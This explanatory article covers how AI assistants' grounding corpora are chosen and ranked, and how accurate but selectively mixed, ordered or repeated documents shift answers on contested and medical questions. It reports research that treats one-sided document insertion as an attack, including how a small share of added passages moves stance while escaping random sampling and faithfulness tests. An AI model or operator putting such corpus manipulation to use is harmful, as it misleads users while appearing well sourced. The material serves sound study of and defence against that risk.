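# How the choice of source documents shapes what AI assistants say

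## What is a grounding corpus, and where are its contents chosen?

A grounding corpus is the set of documents that an AI assistant may search and base its answers on. When a user asks a question, a search component called the retriever ranks the documents by relevance and passes the best few passages to a language model, called the generator, which uses them to write the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues coined the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and showed that swapping in a newer copy updated the answers.

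The operator is the organisation that deploys an assistant and sets its sources and instructions. It is often not the company that built the model. For example, the British government's Government Digital Service says in *DSIT*, a transparency record of October 2025, that it operates GOV.UK Chat, which uses Anthropic's Claude to answer questions about taxes, benefits and similar subjects from official guidance.

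Operators use retrieval to work around the limits of a language model on its own. The model's knowledge freezes when training ends, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, and doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training could add this information, but it requires access to the model's internal parameters, which many suppliers withhold, and it can damage abilities the model already had. A model working from memory also can't point to the passage that supports its answer. With retrieval, the operator can edit a file and the next answer can reflect the change. The user can check the source, and the operator has some control over what the assistant draws on.

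### One question, step by step

A city library might set up an assistant with forty documents: opening hours, loan rules, room bookings, some reading guides and a few notices about library policy. A patron might then type, "Do I have to pay if I bring a book back late?"

Before the patron arrives, software prepares the documents. It first cuts them into passages, usually called chunks, because a whole handbook is too broad to match against a one-line question. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, gives a default length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with each passage repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. GOV.UK Chat instead splits pages along their headings, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Where a cut falls can change what a passage implies. Suppose the library's loan rules read: "We no longer charge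 late fines. After 60 days we bill you for the cost of the book." If the software cuts between those two sentences, a patron shown only the first passage would think there is nothing to pay, because the bill is mentioned in the second.

Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings have coordinates that are close together. The library stores these vectors in an index, and when the patron asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector too.

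The retriever then measures how near the question lies to each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a passage vector d is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

or, in words, the product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It reaches 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 when they have little in common. OpenAI illustrates the advantage over matching words with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question, yet scores 65% on meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words of the three candidates and scores only 28%. In the library, likewise, a passage on "overdue items" can match a question about bringing a book back late.

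Only the top few passages go to the generator, and engineers write how many as k. If the library sets k to three, the generator might receive the loan rules, a paragraph on the returns box and a paragraph on fees for meeting rooms. The other passages do not affect the answer.

Finally, the system assembles a prompt. *Library-Led AI*, by Rodriguez, Szydlowski and Cai, who built a chatbot for the San José State University library, lists the usual contents: the user's question, the retrieved documents, any earlier turns of the conversation, and a system prompt, in which the operator's standing instructions direct the model to answer from the documents. The model writes its reply from these contents, ideally with a link to the page behind each statement. It can also combine passages. In an example from *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella,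 2026), one passage gives a company's revenue as $8 million in 2023 and another gives it as $10 million in 2024. The system answers that revenue rose by 25%, a figure that appears in neither passage.

When the right passage never reaches the generator, the model can still answer some general-knowledge questions from its model prior, which is what it would answer with no retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Their model was tiny by present standards, so a current one would have much more to fall back on. Kim and colleagues hold that the model cannot make up for a missing passage. This is too strong for general knowledge, but it is true of facts found only in the corpus, such as this library's 60-day rule. Asked about late books with nothing retrieved, a model might describe what libraries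 generally do, which may not be what this library does. Operators try to suppress the prior with instructions. For example, the Government Digital Service tells the model behind GOV.UK Chat to disregard its training data, but such an instruction does not remove the training.

### Closed corpus, allow-list, open web

The library's forty documents form a closed corpus, meaning that the operator holds the collection and the retriever can reach nothing outside it. GOV.UK Chat works this way on a larger scale. *About GOV.UK Chat*, the page that introduces the tool to the public, says it answers only from GOV.UK guidance. A closed corpus is separate from training data. The Government Digital Service trains no model. It keeps its pages in its own index, and whenever an editor publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to that index.

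An operator that wants fresher or broader material can let the assistant search the web but restrict it to an allow-list, the only sites or publishers it may retrieve from. OpenAI's *Web search* accepts up to 100 permitted domains. Its sample code, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, permits two US government research databases, PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, along with the sites of the World Health Organization and two US health agencies; it blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. With an allow-list, the operator chooses the publishers, who then decide which documents are available. If the library put the city council's site on its list, the assistant could retrieve a page that the council posted tonight and no librarian had read. An allow-list also restricts only retrieval, so blocking Wikipedia doesn't remove the good deal a model may have learned from it in training.

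The third arrangement is open web search with ranking, which doesn't use the list. In OpenAI's *Web search* settings for agents, an operator gets it by leaving the field for allowed domains empty. A search engine's ranking then determines most of the selection, and the question about late books could return the rules of another city's library. This arrangement is the easiest to confuse with training, because model developers also collect web pages for that purpose. But training changes the model's parameters, while search gives the model a page to use during one conversation. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for the two, GPTBot to gather pages that may go into training and OAI-SearchBot to gather pages for ChatGPT's search results, and a website can allow one and block the other.

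With web search, the model often controls whether a search happens. In a traditional RAG pipeline, the designer fixes the steps. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic systems, the model determines during the conversation whether to retrieve, what to look for and when to stop. Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool* describes how Claude searches for news, prices and other things that change, but answers directly on established facts. An operator can therefore draw up a careful allow-list and still receive answers that rest on the model prior alone, unless the system prompt encourages the model to search more readily. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can also write code to filter the search results before reading them, so a page may appear in the results without being read.

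OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. OpenAI provides the full list of consulted pages in a separate field, which developers have to request.

### The points at which someone chooses

A passage reaches a user only after a series of decisions, some by the operator, some by suppliers and publishers.

- Which documents to admit. GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. The Government Digital Service removed document types likely to contain personal data, and then material it thought unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000, or one page in seven. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, on the tool's wider launch in 2026, gives a figure of 80,000 pages of guidance. In the imaginary library somebody settled on forty documents and passed over the rest of the filing cabinet.

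- What the operator may copy or crawl. A subscription that lets patrons read a newspaper may not let the library load its articles into an assistant. On the web, publishers have a say: a site that refuses OpenAI's search crawler drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, although it can still appear as a bare navigational link. The refusal may not cover visits that a user's own request sets off.

- How to split and label the text. Beyond the length of passages, operators attach labels such as region or date. A filter on those labels removes files before the retriever compares any meanings, so a notice with the wrong label can vanish from every filtered search, however well it answers the question. Tang and colleagues point out that designers commit themselves on such matters before any query exists, when they cannot yet know whether they were right.

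- How to rank. If the library's files still include a leaflet from 2019 that sets a fine of 20 cents a day, similarity of meaning will not reliably place the current rules above it, since both are about late books. The Government Digital Service met this difficulty by reviewing every type of document on GOV.UK and working out, with specialists in content design, a scheme of weights that lifts more current and relevant material. OpenAI lets developers balance matches of meaning against matches of wording, and set a minimum score. A high minimum keeps out irrelevant passages along with some useful ones.

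- How many passages to pass on. The San José chatbot follows a design that typically matches a question with two to four documents; OpenAI's search function returns at most ten results by default and fifty if the developer asks. Arizona State University's *How to Use Knowledge Base (RAG)*, a guide for staff and students who build their own bots, offers a choice between the matching passage, the passage with its neighbours on either side, and the entire document. Including the neighbours would have rescued the library's second sentence about the 60-day bill. Passing on everything is no cure, because models make poorer use of long inputs, particularly of what sits in the middle.

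- When to remove a document. Rodriguez and colleagues copy their library's websites afresh every week, and before the launch in September 2024 they added and removed pages as testers found problems. OpenAI lets a developer set an expiry date for a whole collection, and warns that text from a deleted file may go on turning up for a short while. Where nobody has the job of removal, the 2019 leaflet stays in the index.

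Curation covers all the decisions about what enters, stays in and leaves the corpus. Adding a document only makes it eligible for retrieval. The settings for ranking and for the number of passages determine how much of the curated material anyone sees. Kim and colleagues describe a corpus of 100 passages whose test questions all retrieve the same three, so each answer can score well while 97% of the corpus goes untested.

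### Value choices

For many of these decisions, testing can show which option is better. If splitting the loan rules at their headings produces more correct replies than splitting them every 800 tokens, a librarian who wants correct replies has no reason to object. A value choice, by contrast, is a decision on which people who agree about the facts could still reasonably differ.

Suppose the city council ended late fines by a narrow vote. The library's files contain the library's own accurate statement of the reasons. A councillor who voted against the change wrote a newspaper column, also accurate, arguing that fines kept popular books in circulation. Two librarians may agree on the figures for late returns before and after the vote and still disagree about whether to include the column in the corpus. One thinks patrons use the assistant for help with borrowing and that a council dispute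 is clutter. The other thinks a public library owes its readers both sides of a public decision. A patron who asks why the fines ended could get a different answer depending on which librarian prevails. How much the mix of documents changes an answer has to be measured, and whether selecting accurate documents can amount to taking sides needs a separate argument.

A value choice is implicit when someone makes it without stating it or recognising it as a choice. If the librarians discuss the column, leave it out and record why, their choice is explicit. The choice is implicit if the column is missing because the technician who set up the assistant pointed the crawler at the library's own website, the obvious address to type in, and nobody at the library considered the column.

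## How much does the mix of documents change an assistant's answers?

To measure the effect of the mix, researchers change only the documents and keep the questions, the retriever and the model the same. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, using 210 contested questions on 42 topics, including over-the-counter birth control, standardised testing and electronic voting machines. They added documents that were accurate but argued only one side, then counted how many answers took that side. Each time they added more documents for one side, more answers took that side.

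Yang and colleagues treat the additions as an attack and spend much of the paper on defences, but their measurements don't depend on motive, because the retriever ranks whatever is in the index. A librarian who loads the library's statement on late fines and leaves out the councillor's column also changes the mix.

### Adding accurate documents to one side

The starting corpus held about 52,000 documents, most of them unrelated to the 42 topics. The arguments on those topics, 738 for and 740 against, came from ProCon, a website that collects arguments on both sides of public controversies. A language model wrote the additions from ProCon's material, in passages of 45 to 82 words. Two people checked 252 of the 588 additions. After a review of the doubtful cases, all 252 passed, meaning that the sources supported every verifiable claim and each document argued its intended side. The additions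 therefore gave one side more text but few if any new facts.

For each question, the retriever passed the five top-ranked passages to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote three to five sentences. A separate model coded each answer +1 if it supported the proposition in the question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The stance score is the average of these codes:

s = (1/|Q|) Σ v(a_q)

Here Q is the set of questions with a usable answer, and v(a_q) is the code for the answer to question q. If 100 answers include 50 for, 30 neutral and 20 against, the score is (50 − 20)/100 = +0.30. Yang and colleagues leave out refusals, because counting them as neutral would make a model that often refuses look balanced. In a check of 50 answers, 45 of the codes matched labels that one of the researchers had reviewed.

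The score is an average, so very different sets of answers can get the same score. If half the answers are firmly for and half firmly against, they average to zero, just as a set of even-handed answers would. "For" also doesn't mean left or right, since a person who wants birth control sold over the counter may well oppose standardised tests.

The other quantity is the share of one-sided additions. For a topic with N original ProCon documents and n added ones,

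share = n / (N + n)

so adding 7 documents to 30 gives 7/37, or 18.9%. Yang and colleagues calculated the share for each topic and averaged over the 42. Their highest level, seven added documents per topic, also comes to 18.9%.

| Documents added per topic | Average share | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
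| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

At the top level, answers in favour outnumbered answers against by about 78 out of 209 when the added documents were supportive. When they were opposed, answers against led by about 68. The average scores in the two cases differ by 0.698 per question. A question's score can change by at most 2, from against to for, so more than a third of the questions must have had answers that were coded differently depending on which documents were in the corpus.

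With no documents added, the score was +0.043, slightly on the supportive side. Yang and colleagues test each score against zero rather than against this starting score, which matters most for the smallest additions. For two supporting documents per topic, the 95% confidence interval runs from +0.014 to +0.215. That range excludes zero but includes the starting score, so two supporting documents may have changed very little. Two opposing documents had a clearer effect, and four or more documents clearly shifted the score in either direction. The comparison is a little rough because the baseline answers came from an earlier run and the researchers have no record of the exact model version.

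The 18.9% figure is a share of the ProCon documents on each topic, not of the whole corpus, which also includes neutral Wikipedia passages on the same topics and other documents. The 294 documents added at the top level together made up less than 0.6% of the corpus, so an operator who checked its balance by sampling at random would probably not notice them.

The added documents were about a fifth of the argumentative documents on a topic, but they took up around a third of the space in the prompt. On average, they supplied 1.7 of the five passages when they were supportive and 1.4 when they were opposed. The number of added passages doesn't determine the result by itself, because the other passages in the prompt also matter. In a comparison of ways to pick the five passages, a rule that favoured dissimilar passages selected slightly fewer opposing additions per question than a rule that balanced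 the sides (0.90 versus 0.99), yet its answers leaned further against (−0.148 versus +0.038).

The prompt gave the retrieved documents as much influence as possible by telling the model to use only them, to ground every claim in them, and not to refuse or call them insufficient. An assistant allowed to say that its sources mostly argue one side could behave differently. The experiment also covered only English, one retriever and one source of questions, and its added passages were much more uniform in length than the human-written ones, which ran to 361 words. The experiment is strong evidence that the mix of documents can change answers when the model has to rely on those documents, but the size of the change could be quite different in a particular deployed assistant.

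### Differences between models

Yang and colleagues repeated the top level with four other generators, keeping the questions and the retrieved passages the same.

| Generator | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
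| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |

Four of the five models, from four different companies, have similar gaps. Gemma, an open model from Google, moved about as far as Claude when the additions were supportive but hardly at all when they were opposed (−0.095, with an interval that reaches zero). Gemma also lost the most answers to refusals and content filters, up to 18 of the 210 questions in one condition, while no other model in this comparison lost more than five. Gemma has no score on the unaltered corpus, so it is hard to say whether it leaned towards "for" to begin with or responded less to opposing text.

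### Rank, and the model's own leaning

The order of the passages can matter as well as the mix. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much each position affects the answer. For each of 200 questions in their political test, a model read a few passages and chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. On the effects of animal agriculture, for example, one answer was about personal choice and rural economies and the other was about environmental harm.

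Zhao and colleagues controlled the leaning at each rank by chance. If the passage at rank p comes from the conservative pile with probability m, the average leaning at that rank is

E_p = 2m − 1

which is +1 if the passage is always conservative, −1 if it is always liberal and 0 if it is equally likely to be either. They ran the models on many combinations of these values and fitted a weighted sum:

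R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L

R is the leaning of the answers across all the questions, on the same scale from −1 to +1. Each weight w measures how strongly the answers follow the passage at that rank. L is the model's own leaning, and a small error term accounts for what the sum leaves out.

Suppose the library's assistant passes on three passages for each question about council decisions, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and a leaning of its own of −0.1. These four numbers are invented. Let +1 stand for support for the council. If the top passage supports the council for 80% of the questions, the middle one for 50% and the last for 20%, the three leanings are +0.6, 0 and −0.6. The answers then come out at

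0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.6) − 0.1 = +0.08

or close to even. Now swap the first and last ranks. The mix of passages is still exactly half and half, but the score becomes −0.24 + 0 + 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.28. A librarian who counted the documents on each side would find no difference between the two set-ups.

To test the formula, Zhao and colleagues held back a fifth of the combinations at a time and predicted them from the rest. They did this with four models, on political and gender questions, using two, three or five passages, for 24 settings in total. The formula predicted the unseen combinations in 17 of those settings. On the political questions, its R² ranged from 0.899 to 0.987, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The lowest R², 0.398, was for Gemma 2 with five passages on the gender questions, many of which it refused to answer.

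The fitted weights differed by model. On political questions, Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to the first passages, Mistral gave more weight to the beginning and the end, and Qwen spread its weight fairly evenly. Each passage counted for less as the number of passages grew. A few weights in the gender test were negative, meaning that a passage leaning one way was associated with answers leaning the other way. This suggests that passages interact in ways a simple sum leaves out.

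All four models were small by present standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, and they had to answer A or B. A deployed assistant can describe both positions, so the formula's weights shouldn't be applied to it. The formula does fit the newer results in one respect. If supporting and opposing additions are about equally strong, averaging the two runs should cancel their effects and give the model's score without additions. For Claude, the average of +0.373 and −0.325 is +0.024, near the +0.043 that Yang and colleagues measured with nothing added. For Gemma 4, the average is +0.11, which suggests that part of the imbalance in its results existed before the additions.

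The gender test shows how a retriever's ranking can exaggerate the imbalance of a corpus. Each question was about a notable person in an occupation, with a man and a woman as the options, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. The corpus, built from Wikipedia biographies, scored −0.491, which corresponds to about 75% men. The retriever's top passage for each question scored −0.8 overall, or 90% men. Llama's answers were nearly balanced without retrieval, at −0.073, but also scored −0.8 when it was given that one passage.

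### Wording and framing

The mix of documents can change what an answer emphasizes without changing its position. The library's assistant might explain the end of late fines in terms of poorer families' access to books, or in terms of how quickly popular titles come back. Both answers could be neutral about the decision and still leave a patron with different ideas of what was at stake.

In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of effect using 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 and its treatment. Some promoted drugs that health regulators had not approved for the disease, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others came from the mainstream literature. The researchers used a statistical method to find words that tend to occur together, and an expert interpreted the clusters as ways of talking about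 the subject. One group of texts recommended the disputed drugs, another covered the pandemic's effects on mental health, and others focused on research ethics or used rigorous-looking statistics to suggest that the drugs saved lives.

Four models then answered 36 questions, with and without retrieved texts from the matching group. Salari and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how close the answers were to the group's texts in meaning and in vocabulary. With retrieval, average similarity to the texts on disputed treatments rose from 0.80 to 0.87 in meaning and from 0.66 to 0.72 in vocabulary. For the texts that used statistics to argue for the drugs, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.88. For the texts on research ethics, neither average changed.

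The study supports the narrow conclusion that answers pick up the vocabulary and emphasis of the retrieved texts, which a stance score would not capture. Greater similarity doesn't show that an answer agrees with those texts, since one that reported the case for hydroxychloroquine and rejected it would share much of the same language. The ordinary prompt also told the models to use only the retrieved texts, so some increase in similarity was almost certain. The paper's most striking example, in which Gemini first dismisses hydroxychloroquine and then recommends it, came from a change of prompt with no retrieval. The models were old by late 2026, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which differences under the ordinary prompt are statistically significant.

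The user's wording also affects the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put questions on ten political topics to ten models, swapping contested terms while keeping the substance of each question the same. The swap reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and in 4.2% for closed ones. The experiment tested the wording of questions, not the choice of source documents, but in an assistant with retrieval, a patron who asks about "penalties for poor families" may get different passages from one who asks about "charges for late books".

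### When does the model prior outweigh the documents?

Models have political leanings before they retrieve any documents. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers leaned towards a larger welfare state, stronger environmental protection and a liberal society, and against restrictive migration policy. Most had hardly any leaning on law and order, so documents on that subject would presumably change their answers more easily.

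Zhao and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval, using a corpus with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. Retrieval moved Qwen and Llama much closer to the middle, but both still leaned liberal. Qwen scored −0.80 (strongly liberal) without retrieval, −0.32 with one retrieved passage and −0.42 with five. Llama went from −0.72 to −0.30 and −0.25. The retriever's top results leaned slightly liberal, at −0.12, which accounts for some of the remaining lean but not all of it.

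Retrieval made the other two models, Gemma and Mistral, far more willing to take a side, which may matter as much to a user as which side they took. Gemma refused 89% of the questions without documents and 15.5% with one passage. Mistral refused 65.5% without documents, and because Zhao and colleagues count a refusal as zero, this pulled its score towards balance, to −0.225. Among the questions it did answer, its leaning was about −0.65. Its score with a passage was −0.32, so the passage roughly halved its leaning even though the overall score moved away from balance.

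Arguments can reverse a model's position as well as weaken it. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) recorded a model's stance on political claims, then added arguments for the opposite view to the prompt, and the stance flipped. A persuasive column in the corpus could have a similar effect if the retriever passed it to the model. An outdated page can also make the model get a fact wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

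Instructions to be fair have influenced answers less than the passages have. Yang and colleagues added a warning that the documents might be unbalanced and asked Claude to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. With the same passages, the score moved toward zero from +0.373 to +0.256 in one direction and only from −0.325 to −0.291 in the other. A model that reads three supporting passages and one opposing passage can give the opposing one more attention, but if the prompt also limits it to the passages provided, it can't add arguments from other documents.

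In these tests of stance with retrieval, the prompt directed the model to the supplied text, so they don't show how much the model's prior stance would matter in an assistant that is also allowed to draw on its training. It might matter more, since Truth Search AI, the search tool on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, gave answers that resembled those of its supplier, Perplexity, despite using different sources.

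### Preferences for particular sources

The model prior includes associations with publishers as well as opinions on issues. Yang and colleagues inserted only the body of each document, without a title, so their results largely exclude the effect of those associations. Many assistants, however, show the model where a passage came from.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how outlets' names affect which news articles models choose. For each of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that groups coverage by political leaning, models had to choose one of three articles, one each from a left, a centre and a right outlet. In some runs the researchers hid the outlets' names, and in others they swapped the names between articles. Most of the larger models favoured left and centre outlets. This preference followed the name, so they chose right-leaning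 articles more often when those articles carried a left or centre outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Smaller models were less affected by the names.

An earlier and smaller test, *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), found a similar pattern in citations. ChatGPT and Claude cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN far more often than Fox News or the New York Post. The pattern was less clear in Gemini, which mostly cited outlets outside the researchers' list.

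Favouring some outlets can be reasonable, since some publishers are more reliable than others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this preference can override quality, using 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. In cases where the model picked just one of the two, it picked the worse result a median of 68% of the time when that result came from a source it favoured and the better one came from a source it avoided. When the sources were reversed, the median was 2%. Swapping the source labels on otherwise identical results confirmed that the name itself had an effect. In the search for papers, a favoured label raised the selection rate by 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

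Several of these models came out in 2026, and within the Qwen and Llama families the newer versions had stronger preferences, so the effect doesn't seem to be fading. Song and colleagues didn't test contested questions. If the pattern holds for those questions, two corpora with the same number of documents on each side could produce different answers because one side's documents come from better-known publishers.

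Repeating a claim can lead a model to favour it over a claim from a source the model would otherwise prefer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on their training to choose between them. The models tended to favour government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when two social media accounts separately stated the same fact, every model favoured their version over the government source's. Repeating a single account's statement had nearly the same effect. When the researchers instead listed both accounts above one copy of the statement, the models mostly favoured the government source, which suggests that the number of copies mattered more than the number of accounts behind them.

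These were factual conflicts with a forced choice, and a policy debate may work differently. Still, the library's crawler could easily collect the council's statement from a news page, a newsletter and an FAQ page, but the councillor's column only once. A list of the distinct views in the corpus would not show that difference. Repetition may also help explain the stance results, because the added documents restated arguments from ProCon in new words.

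### Why tests of faithfulness miss one-sidedness

Developers often evaluate a RAG system by its faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved passages support what the answer says. A typical test splits the answer into separate claims and calculates

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

This helps catch made-up claims. If the library's assistant tells a patron that the bill for a lost book arrives after 30 days, but the figure in the passage is 60, the score falls.

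Suppose a patron asks whether ending late fines was a good idea. An assistant with only the library's statement in its corpus might say yes and give two reasons from the statement, while one with only the councillor's column might say no and give two reasons from the column. The retrieved passages support every claim in both answers, so both score 1. The test compares the answer with the passages the model received, so a document that was never retrieved can't lower the score. An answer that added the missing side from the model's training would score worse, because no passage would support the extra claims.

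Yang and colleagues make this point about RAGAS, a common set of tests for RAG systems. RAGAS also measures whether an answer is relevant to the question and whether the retriever found suitable passages, but a one-sided passage can still be fully relevant. Some retrieval tests compare the passages with a reference answer, and these could reveal a gap, but only if the reference answer includes both sides.

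Using the corpus without any additions, they had a model grade Claude's answers from 1 to 5, first when Claude was given the ordinary top five passages and then when it was given a balanced selection and the warning about imbalance. The grade for covering the relevant arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51, while the grade for support from sources barely changed, from 4.81 to 4.79.

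## How can a corpus of accurate documents still take sides?

Yang and colleagues added passages to their corpus that deliberately argued for one side. A corpus can also favor one side even if none of its authors meant to argue. Official guidance gives careful figures and cites its evidence, but it usually ends in advice, which depends on how its authors weighed one outcome against another. An operator who loads one body's guidance also adopts that weighing, often without noticing.

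### Three correct answers to one question

Suppose three operators each build a health assistant with a closed corpus. One uses the guidance of an independent American expert panel, another that of an American charity and the last that of Britain's health service. A woman of 42 with an average risk of breast cancer asks each assistant, "When should I start having mammograms?" (Mammograms are breast X-rays.)

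The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Breast Cancer* (2024) recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74. The American Cancer Society, which last revised its advice in July 2026, recommends one every year from 45 to 54, then every one or two years, and gives women the option of starting at 40. According to the NHS's *Who breast screening is for* (reviewed October 2025), women get their first invitation between 50 and 53, then another every three years until they turn 71.

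| Source | Routine start | Answer for a woman of 42 | Mammograms by the end of age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 40 | Start now | 11 |
| American Cancer Society | 45 | Start now if you wish, otherwise at 45 | 13 |
| NHS | 50 to 53 | Wait for your invitation | 3 or 4 |

The last column assumes that she starts at the routine age and, under the American Cancer Society's advice, switches to a mammogram every two years at 55. She has the fewest mammograms under the advice with the latest start, but she doesn't have the most under the advice with the earliest.

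Each assistant could cite its source correctly and pass a test of faithfulness. But depending on which one she asked, the woman would be told that she is two years late, that the choice is hers, or that she has at least eight years to wait.

### How each body weighs benefits against harms

Screening prevents some deaths by finding cancers early. It also produces false positives, in which further tests find no cancer, and overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers are harmless, so they offer to treat them all.

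The US Preventive Services Task Force used six computer models to compare starting breast cancer screening at 40 with starting at 50. For every 1,000 women screened over a lifetime, starting at 40 prevents about 1.3 more deaths from breast cancer. It also adds about two overdiagnosed cancers and about 516 false positives, an increase of about 60%, to 1,376 (a woman can have several). That is about 400 extra false positives for each additional death prevented.

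To get from these figures to a starting age, someone has to compare the outcomes. One way to write the comparison is

net benefit = D − fF − oO

where D, F and O are the extra deaths prevented, false positives and overdiagnosed cancers, and f and o are the harm of one false positive and one overdiagnosed cancer, as fractions of a death. Suppose two people accept the task force's figures and agree that an overdiagnosed cancer is a tenth as bad as a death. One thinks a false positive is a thousandth as bad, which gives 1.3 − 0.52 − 0.2 = +0.58, so screening should start at 40. The other has seen a friend go through weeks of fear and a biopsy, and puts it at one three-hundredth. That gives 1.3 − 1.72 − 0.2 = −0.62, so screening should wait. These weights are invented, but the models can't supply the real ones. The task force judged the net benefit to be moderate, and it leaves the cost of screening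 out of its assessment altogether.

In *Breast Cancer Screening for Women at Average Risk*, Oeffinger, Fontham and colleagues (2015) explained the American Cancer Society's starting age. They put more weight on false positives that lead to a biopsy than on those that lead only to more imaging. Among women who start yearly screening at 40, 61.3% have at least one false positive within ten years, but only 7.0% have one that leads to a recommendation for a biopsy. They graded starting at 45 as a "strong" recommendation and the option of starting at 40 as "qualified", which means in part that women's own values could lead them to different decisions.

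The British case for waiting emphasizes the harms of screening. In *Breast Cancer*, health minister Dalton (2026) told Parliament that the health service offers screening only where robust evidence shows more good than harm. Younger women have a lower risk of breast cancer, and their denser breast tissue makes mammograms less accurate, so Dalton warned of distress and unnecessary treatment for women without cancer. The public leaflet, *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, explains the starting age by saying that most breast cancers develop after 50. That is a reason to screen older women, but it doesn't show that screening at 45 would do more harm than good.

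Some of this disagreement is about facts. The task force recommended 50 as the routine starting age in 2016, and lowered it after new modelling and a rise in breast cancer among women in their forties. Its earlier advice also left more of the decision to the patient. Women who valued the possible benefit above the possible harm could start in their forties, as its chairman explained in Healio's *USPSTF breast cancer screening recommendations remain unchanged despite controversy* (2016). The bodies also have different jobs, since the NHS invites women to screening while the American bodies advise doctors and patients.

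A comparison within the United States avoids some of these complications. In April 2026 the American College of Physicians, which represents doctors of internal medicine, kept 50 as the age for routine screening. It used the task force's systematic reviews as well as Canadian and European ones, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. The college's *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo* (2026) concluded that for women in their forties, the harms may outweigh uncertain benefits. *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (Qaseem, Harrod and colleagues, 2026) therefore tells doctors to discuss the patient's risk, values and preferences, and to screen her every two years if she wants it. The two expert groups had much the same evidence but chose different defaults, partly because they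 judged its certainty differently and partly because they weighed it differently.

### Five routes from accuracy to one-sidedness

A curator who wants only American medical bodies still has to decide whose authority counts, because those bodies recommend starting mammograms at 40, 45 or 50 (Neergaard, *When should you get a mammogram?*, 2026). The American College of Radiology wants yearly mammograms from 40 (Yee, *ACR's new breast cancer screening guidance focuses on minority women*). One curator might prefer the radiologists because they know the images best, while another might prefer the general physicians because they don't earn their living from mammograms. *ACP Updates Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that the radiologists called the physicians' new advice "outdated and hyperbolic" and warned that it could contribute to thousands of deaths.

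Leaving out a topic can matter as much as choosing a side on it. The task force's statement doesn't apply to women with a high-risk variant of the BRCA genes. The American Cancer Society's page covers them and recommends a yearly MRI scan and mammogram, typically from age 30. If the corpus holds only the task force's statement, the assistant may give a woman with such a variant the advice for women at average risk, or an answer based on its training data. Every document in the corpus is accurate, so neither checking them one by one nor testing whether answers are faithful to them will reveal the gap.

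Countries and professions also have their own rules. Often a simple fact, such as where the user lives, determines which rule applies. A woman in England who asks when her breast screening invitation will come needs the NHS page, while a woman in Manitoba, Canada, needs to know that the eligible age there drops to 40 on 31 December 2026 (Gerrard, 2026, *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40*). But if the woman in England asks whether she *should* have a mammogram at 42, the invitation age doesn't answer her question. A curator who includes only local rules has substituted a national programme's policy for medical advice.

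Wording and framing can bias an answer even where the sources agree. *Your guide to NHS breast screening* calls the discovery of a harmless cancer the main risk of screening. The American Cancer Society's page lists this risk after discomfort and missed cancers and describes it as a "small chance". Both statements can be true, but an assistant will leave a different impression depending on which one it repeats.

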